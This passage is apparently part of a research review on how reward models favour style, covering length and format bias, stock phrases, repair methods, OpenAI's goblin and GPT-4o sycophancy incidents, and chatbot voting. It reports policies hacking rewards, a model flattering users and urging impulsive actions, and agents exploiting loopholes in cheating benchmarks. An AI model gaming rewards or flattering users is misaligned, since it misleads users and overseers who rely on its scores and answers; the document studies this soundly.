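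The 43% comes from one policy, one PRM and one amount of training. Earlier work on length suggests that such a share can vary widely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on reward models learned from three preference datasets. They grouped responses by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Responses in a group have similar lengths, so they attributed to length the part of the total gain that did not appear within groups.

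| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |

On WebGPT, the policy's average response length rose from 100 tokens before training to 230 after, so few responses from before and after training were similar in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the estimated share of the reward gain due to length was 85%.

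Grouping answers by length does not isolate the effect of length, because a longer answer may also contain more information. Reber and colleagues found that, for several leading reward models, the double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. The percentages in the table may therefore partly reflect useful detail in the longer answers.

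Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length, up to a target. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the simulated annotators have for long answers cannot fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced even longer answers on both datasets but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length apparently changed something else that the annotators valued.

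*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models trained with verifiers on mathematics and then tested on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Many evaluation programs look for the final answer inside a box made with mathematical markup and may miss an answer stated in ordinary prose. Training teaches some models to use the box, so their measured accuracy can rise even if their answers do not improve.

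Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that accepts both forms. On one test, the apparent gain fell from 30.6 percentage points to 9.8. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain was due to format, but the share was about 2% for one 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method. The untrained 32B model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained one rarely did so unasked. These results concern measured accuracy rather than a learned reward, but the gap between the two shares is a good reason not to apply one model's percentage to another.

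### Rewards that contain only style

Researchers can also build a reward entirely from surface features, so that all of the reward gain comes from style, and then measure how much worse the answers get.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer legal questions. Its reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored both whether it did so and whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions from 16 legal tasks, the results were:

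| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Accuracy fell because the model stopped giving answers. It is unclear whether the model could still reason as well as before. The 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions the corresponding figure fell from 54.2% to 20% (one correct answer out of five).

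Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that abstaining is the best response to such a reward. They assume that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length whether or not it gives an answer. A policy that never answers then scores at least as well as any policy with the same surface features, and strictly better than one that sometimes gives a short, plain answer, because such answers score lower.

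The proof shows that the reward does not penalize leaving out the answer. This is weaker than showing that the reward pushes the policy to leave it out. Under the assumption, adding "Answer: Yes" to the end of a long essay would not lower the reward, and in practice the two extra words could even raise it slightly by adding length.

The push probably came from the limit of 256 tokens per response. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, which left no room for an answer that had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or the limit cut its answers off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two. The experiment also used only one random seed.

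They suggest adding a reward for correctness, but a small one would not be enough to favor short answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the style reward, while the trained policy's responses averaged about 1.0. The bonus for a correct answer would have to exceed about 2 points for a bare correct answer to outscore a long response without one.

A smaller experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for putting the final answer between two tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20 of 100, the share in the right format had already reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. After that, the format reward was nearly saturated, and there was no reward for correct answers to raise accuracy again.

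The same model also neglected format when it was rewarded only for correct answers, and its use of the required format fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A weighted sum of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and format use from 0.390 to 0.838. Each result comes from a single run, so the small gain in accuracy is much less certain than the collapse under the format reward.

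A reward for format can improve accuracy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), such a reward improved performance on mathematics as fast as a reward for correctness during the first 15 steps, but then brought almost no further improvement, even after 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also reports that a format reward significantly improved the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though less than rewarding correct answers did.

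A plausible explanation is that these models could already solve many of the problems but often failed to present a readable answer. Teaching them the format would then raise measured accuracy quickly, until the only errors left were real mistakes in solving the problems. The half-billion-parameter model started with less problem-solving ability, and its training did nothing to preserve it.

### Stock phrases under a reward for honesty

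Style can also spread when the preference labels are not about style. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained models to talk to users while holding sensitive information, such as news of a data breach. A lie detector used a language model's internal activations to flag responses that looked deceptive. A simulated careful labeller, who preferred the truth, judged the flagged responses, and a simulated cheap labeller, who preferred a lie that the detector had missed, judged the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then used it to train a policy.

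GPT-4o checked the policies' responses for signs of reward hacking. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". The Llama models' responses showed milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information.

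Many of the templated Qwen responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the template is a stylistic shortcut that earns a high reward whatever the content. The labels were based on whether a response was true and whether the detector had flagged it, not on its wording. But honest answers in these scenarios often deliver bad news, and "Unfortunately, I must disclose" is a natural way to begin them, so a reward model could easily have learned to reward the opening along with the honesty. The policy was also trained to imitate preferred responses before reinforcement learning, which may partly explain its use of the phrase.

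GPT-4o rated the severity of templates and odd text from 0 to 1. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.30 and the smallest Llama model 0.25. Scores fell as the Llama models increased in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and fell less regularly among the Qwen models. The experiment did not measure how much reward the phrases earned, so it has no figure comparable to the 43%.

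## Experiments that remove style from the learned reward

If a policy improves after researchers remove style from its reward, then rewarding style had partly limited its performance. Rewording a trained policy's answers cannot show this, because it measures only how much the style added to the reward.

Removing style is the main alternative to adding a score for the reasoning process. It corrects the scorer, and it works for tasks such as counselling and fiction, which have no final answer to check and often no chain of reasoning to score. A process score may need the same correction, because the 43% style share arose under a process reward model.

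### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, which together predict the annotators' choices. The training loss pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The length output can then account for choices that depended on length, and the quality output can account for the rest. During reinforcement learning, *ODIN* discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone.

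Language models that judge responses often favour long ones, so Chen and colleagues compared the highest judge score each method reached at a given response length. ODIN scored higher than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty or a cap on the reward, even though Chen and colleagues tried more settings for those methods. A stronger KL penalty kept responses short, but also lowered their scores and kept the policy close to its starting point.

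### Balancing artifacts in the training data

ODIN handles one artifact that its designers knew about. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried in *RRM* to remove artifacts without listing them. In their causal account, a preference can depend on how well a response serves the prompt, or on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. Ordinary preference data cannot always separate these two influences, because both responses in every pair address the prompt.

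Their robust reward model (RRM) therefore also trains on responses borrowed from other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. For a question about baking, for example, a plain answer about baking might beat a long, well-formatted answer about tax. Many of the borrowed responses that lose won their original comparisons, so artifacts become about equally common among winners and losers. The researchers kept only the added pairs whose labels an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, and the training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

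The proof that the added pairs remove the influence of artifacts has a gap. A reward model could score the on-topic response higher when there is only one, score both responses equally when neither is on topic, and score the longer response higher when both are. It would fit all the added pairs perfectly but still reward length in policy training, where nearly every response is on topic.

The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. To test the models, they sampled 8 or 64 new responses to each prompt and added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of them, so it carried no information about quality. When each model chose the best response, the RRM chose ones with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

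They also trained policies on pairs of responses that different reward models had ranked, and compared the results with GPT-4's responses:

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The RRM policy gained 19 points with the length adjustment but only about 2 points without it. The estimate of its improvement therefore depends on how well the adjustment corrects for the judge's own bias toward longer responses.

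RRM's accuracy on comparisons of reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A reward model learns little about errors in reasoning from borrowed responses, because even a false derivation uses the prompt's numbers. The model would be right to prefer the fluent wrong solution to the price problem over any borrowed response, but it would learn nothing from that comparison about whether the solution's third step is correct.

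### Editing a trained reward model

Developers can also remove a feature without retraining. Most reward models convert a response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, w · h. Suppose that responses with a certain style differ from others along a direction v of length 1 in the space of hidden states. One can then change the weights:

new w = w − α (w · v) v

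With α = 1, moving along v no longer changes the score.

Fein and colleagues find such directions from pairs that differ in one known property. For length, they subtract the average hidden state of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct answers. They remove the direction from the hidden state instead of from the weights, which has the same effect on a weighted sum. They call the method mechanistic reward shaping.

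On a separate benchmark, the method reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model that favoured long answers. For one of the newer models that had overcorrected, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. It can therefore correct a bias in either direction. But when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, removing nearly all of the remaining correlation with length raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

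The method also reduced biases about expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but it failed for sycophancy, because making a reward model less favourable to users' wrong suggestions also made it less favourable to their correct ones. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They classify this as a complex bias that a single direction does not capture. This is discouraging because a model's manner of writing includes much more of its style than length does.

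In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) started from a reward model's mistakes instead of a known property. They built matched pairs of good and flawed responses, many about law and compliance, with flaws such as unsupported authority or missing caveats. For each reward model, they took the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst in these professional fields and found the pairs in which it preferred the flawed response. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the difference between the two responses' hidden states to get a direction, then removed all of these directions from the weights.

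Across eight reward models, this edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The chosen α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. The formula leaves the edited model with 1 − α times its old sensitivity to v, so any α above 1 reverses the preference. At 2.5, the model penalises the feature 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it. That may help on the test pairs, but it risks the same overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length.

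To see how much of this was style, Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of good responses. Its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The shared part is the square of the cosine, about 16%. The style direction is related to length by construction, but it captures more than length, since a pair's difference along it had a correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. It seems to include other things that tend to come with longer answers, such as elaboration and confidence.

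Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each hacking direction added 5.3 points, while removing the full directions added 16.7. The overlap therefore does not make style the main cause of these mistakes. HARVE did not target the benchmark's category in which polished writing hides errors, and average accuracy there fell slightly, from 79.8% to 78.7%.

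In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to PRMs. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They look for features whose activity differs between high-scoring incorrect steps and all other steps. They then score each step with such a feature set to a range of values, rather than deleted, and average the scores, weighting each by how common its value is.

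For example, suppose a stock phrase appears in 30% of steps, and a PRM scores a certain step 0.9 with the phrase and 0.5 without it. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whether or not the step contains the phrase.

Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide three language models' search for solutions. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Adjusting randomly chosen features hardly changed the scores. But a feature that marks wrong steps that received high scores need not be stylistic. It might represent a type of mathematical error that the PRM detects internally but doesn't penalise enough, and adjusting it would also improve accuracy.

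None of these three experiments trained a policy on the edited scores. They show that particular features influence a scorer, but training a policy would also search for remaining features that raise the score.

### Corrupted expert solutions

Some learned rewards come from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A model called a discriminator learns to distinguish expert solutions from the policy's own, and the policy is rewarded for solutions that resemble the expert ones. The simplest discriminator may learn only the experts' style, since that is often enough to tell the two apart.

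Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called R-AIRL that makes style a poor clue:

| | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's style | Original expert solutions | Expert solutions with errors added |
| Policy's style | Solutions with the expert's answer | Solutions with a different answer |

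The errors added to the school mathematics solutions include flipped arithmetic signs, altered numbers and a final answer swapped with an earlier number. A discriminator that recognised only expert style would accept the corrupted solutions and reject the policy's correct ones.

Fanconi and colleagues measured the reward's correlation with correctness and format, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The correlation with correctness was 0.18 with the simple labels, 0.47 after they labelled the policy's solutions by their answers, and 0.54 after they added corrupted solutions. The full method also reduced the correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

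The policy's accuracy rose from 31% to 56% with the answer-based labels, and corrupted solutions added at most 2 points more. Most of the benefit in training therefore came from comparing the policy's answers with the experts', which is close to having a verifier. Corrupted solutions helped more when the reward was used to choose among finished solutions. Choosing by reward improved accuracy by 18 points with flipped signs, compared with 8 points without corruption. A different approach multiplies the discriminator's reward directly by correctness.

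### Limiting how much style can earn

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and limit what any response can earn from it. Their method, Preference As Reward, compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt:

training reward = σ(score of response − score of reference)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the training reward is the probability that the response would beat the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. A stylistic device worth one point raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73 if the response starts level with the reference. If the response starts four points ahead, the same device raises the reward only from 0.98 to 0.99.

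Fu and colleagues limit the reward for two reasons. Their training algorithm uses a second model to predict future reward, and very large rewards make those predictions unstable. They also found that reward hacking tends to begin once the score passes a certain level, so they want the incentive to weaken above that level.

In a trial by Fu and colleagues with a 2-billion-parameter policy, their method, Preference As Reward, had the highest win rate at the end of training. Under several other methods, including ODIN, win rates fell while rewards kept rising. Preference As Reward does not change the order of the scores, so a stylish wrong answer that scored higher than a plain correct one still scores higher. They say that reward hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough, and that their method gives developers more time to stop before it happens.

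The benefit may also be smaller under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the small remaining differences between responses that all score far above the reference.

### Penalties written during training

The most direct evidence comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, looks for bad habits while the policy is learning them. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and the list drops penalties that no longer apply to any response. A second language model checks every response against the list:

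training reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling replies and on short stories. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Reward-model score, end | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, end |
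|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and fell much less. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges gave similar results for counselling.

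Much of the decline in counselling was stylistic. The score for natural, unformulaic language fell from 3.29 to 2.52 between the best point and the end, while the score for clinical competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The improvement under Dynalize is harder to attribute to style alone, because some penalties concern substance, such as telling clients what they have realised before they have said so. The method also uses the judgement of a capable language model, which might have improved the policy even if the reward model had no stylistic bias.

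The penalty also has more effect if it is introduced before nearly every reply begins with "Okay". If all 16 replies in a GRPO group begin this way, they all lose the same 0.5 points and the penalty has no effect on training. When 60% of replies begin this way, almost every group has at least one that doesn't. At 95%, about 44% of groups would have no exceptions if the replies were independent.

### Whether repairs can keep up with the policy

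The main objection to all this work is that each repair removes only the biases that someone found or modelled. Baldo and colleagues tested this by retraining their counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000. In each new pair, a reply with none of the known bad habits beat a reply with at least one. When they trained a new policy on the repaired model, reward again rose while benchmark scores fell, and the habits the policy learned were mostly different.

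The test was somewhat harsh because the preferred replies in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so retraining on them may have strengthened any undiscovered bias. This problem also didn't show up in accuracy on held-out comparisons, which was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after it.

Repairs may achieve little at first if a scorer has many small stylistic preferences. In the earlier example of a scorer with 20, removing five reduces the policy's possible gain from style only from 0.16 points to about 0.12. But if one large preference accounts for most of the gain, as length did in some of the early experiments, a single repair can help a great deal.

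The objection applies less to methods that don't need a list of biases. RRM can reduce any artifact that is independent of the prompt, and Preference As Reward limits the gain from every feature, known or unknown. Dynalize finds new habits as they appear, but only those that a language model detects and labels as harmful. In practice, the repairs mostly allow longer training before quality declines.

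Reasoning tasks pose a harder problem, because a scorer without stylistic bias can still fail to recognise errors. These methods mainly shrink the style term in the simple formula for a learned reward, while k, the sensitivity to real quality, may stay as low as before. A reward model that ignored style completely could still give a high score to an error such as "the changes cancel, so the price is 80 euros".

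## Evidence from deployed chatbots

The experiments so far were done in research settings, mostly with small models. Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish details of their rewards, but OpenAI has twice traced an unwanted habit of ChatGPT to the rewards used to train it. Public votes on chatbots show how strongly length, formatting and tone influence the human preferences from which developers learn rewards.

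### The goblin audit

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes a response that called ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains how the company looked for the cause.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at first. It did not publish the underlying rates, so the percentages don't show how common either word was.

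With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses did.

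A playful prompt might lead a model to mention goblins even if the reward didn't favor them, so OpenAI also examined its training runs. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

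Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both invite mentions of creatures and earn high rewards. It also resembles the comparison GRPO makes within a group, although OpenAI does not name its algorithm. But it does not isolate the effect of the word, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted this reward to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblins with plainer nouns and scoring the responses again would show whether the word itself raised the reward. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure the size of the bonus.

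This hardly affects the spread of the word, because training makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including a "goblin" that only happened to appear in the jokes.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Training would have this effect if it raised the log-probability of these words by a similar amount in every context. For example, the rate might triple from 2% to 6% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

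Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such a habit stays confined to the prompt that produced it. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one system prompt throughout each run. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In a run with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

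This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which the habit spread beyond a playful prompt. Measurement may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues measure the change in percentage points, and because ordinary answers almost never mention goblins, a rise of a fraction of a point can still be a large proportional increase. The order of training may matter too. When the researchers first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, later training under other prompts spread it nearly everywhere, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

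OpenAI's models may have gone through something similar, because the company reuses model outputs as training data. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which a reward for playfulness makes the word "goblin" more common in the model's responses, some of those responses become demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the word more common still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's demonstration data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but judged most mentions of frogs legitimate.

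The loop makes the habit harder to remove than a faulty reward alone would. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often as a result. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted by Mother Jones.

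The relapse shows that the habit no longer depended on users choosing Nerdy. OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reward or only the reused data, so it is unclear which of them kept the habit going.

Zhao and colleagues tested another way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. While training a model under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a KL penalty on changes in its behaviour without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. The penalty does not correct the reward, but it might have kept goblins out of conversations with users who had not asked for a nerdy persona.

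### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI dealt with a more serious case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the rewards.

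OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

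Changes that are harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flattering reply scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.2 points higher on each of two new signals. With either new signal alone, the frank reply still scores 0.1 points higher overall, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher. Training then starts to push the policy toward flattery, which testing the signals one at a time would not reveal.

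OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a comparison like the one in the goblin audit, so the evidence that a particular reward caused the behaviour is weaker here.

The account gives more detail on why nobody stopped the launch. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. The user trial was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A policy that had learned to exploit the ratings would also do well in the trial.

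OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

Sycophancy is only partly stylistic. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that counting phrases can measure a tic, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A model can flatter a user without using a stock phrase, or repeat a stock phrase while correcting a false claim.

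### Style in public votes

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of responses. Like the study of Compar:IA, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. These features are the length of the response and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each enters the model as the difference between the two responses' values divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 when the responses have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

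After rescaling the features to make them comparable, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response with a one-unit advantage in length wins 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots, compared with 51% for the same advantage in lists. However, the coefficients depend on which features the model includes. Without length, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because longer responses tend to contain more lists.

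Some rankings changed considerably:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank much more than controlling for length did, although length had the larger coefficient. A chatbot's rank depends both on how strongly voters respond to a feature and on how much its answers differ from competitors' answers on that feature.

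Arena, the leaderboard's team, later added emojis and tone to its controls, using a language model to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which the team attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. With these controls applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

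Both analyses are observational, as their publishers acknowledge, so controlling for length may remove credit that a chatbot deserved. Unmeasured features, such as a confident manner, can still inflate its estimated strength. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate these effects.

Optimisation can magnify even a six-point advantage in votes. A reward model that learned this preference would give the longer response an extra 0.249 points. With β = 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of such a response by about 12.

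### How common such habits are, and whether reasoning suffers

OpenAI's two reports show that unwanted habits have reached widely used products and that, in the goblin case, the habit spread beyond the setting where a reward favoured it. They don't show how common such habits are in chatbots generally, because a company can only investigate and publish the cases it notices.

Users' complaints cannot establish the rate either. Wu and colleagues reviewed public discussions and research on models from eight developers up to October 1, 2026. They found both complaints about repetitive prose and praise for clearer writing, but had no way of knowing how many conversations these were based on. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models. They propose counting the share of responses that contain a phrase and, separately, the share in which readers judge it unnecessary. Researchers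 would also need to record the exact model and date, because a developer can replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026 to correct one that repeated its actions.

Some developers publish measurements of sycophancy. In an automated audit by Anthropic, which Wu and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. These averages do not measure how often either model is sycophantic in everyday conversations.

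The reward hacking rates that the security company Gray Swan published in late 2026 measure how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without completing a task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't cover reward hacking through style, so a model with a rate near zero could still have a stylistic habit such as mentioning a goblin in every answer. Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11% for Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

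*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the goblins as reward hacking. This is reasonable, but it is unclear whether the models reasoned any worse. A goblin in a metaphor need not affect the argument around it, and OpenAI published no measure of answer quality to compare with the reward.

A warmer tone gives more reason for concern. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics and coding could have missed a similar loss of accuracy in the GPT-4o update.

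## Training on final answers alone

A verifier that compares the final answer with a known solution gives no credit for a warm tone or a mention of goblins, so training on this outcome reward alone avoids most of the problems with style. But training stalls once the policy nearly always gives the right answer, even if its reasoning could still improve. Until then, training reinforces any reasoning that reaches the right answer, including bad reasoning.

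### How often a group gives no signal

If all responses in a GRPO group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the policy. Any KL penalty in the objective still pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens when all the responses are correct or all are wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of eight:

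| Chance of solving the problem | All 8 correct | All 8 wrong | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 43% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% | 0% | 92% |

Each row describes a single problem. For a set of problems that the policy solves 90% of the time on average, at least 43% of groups give no signal, and the share rises if some problems are harder than others. In the extreme case, the policy always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, so no group gives any signal. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. At 99% accuracy, a group needs 69 responses to have a better than even chance of containing a mistake.

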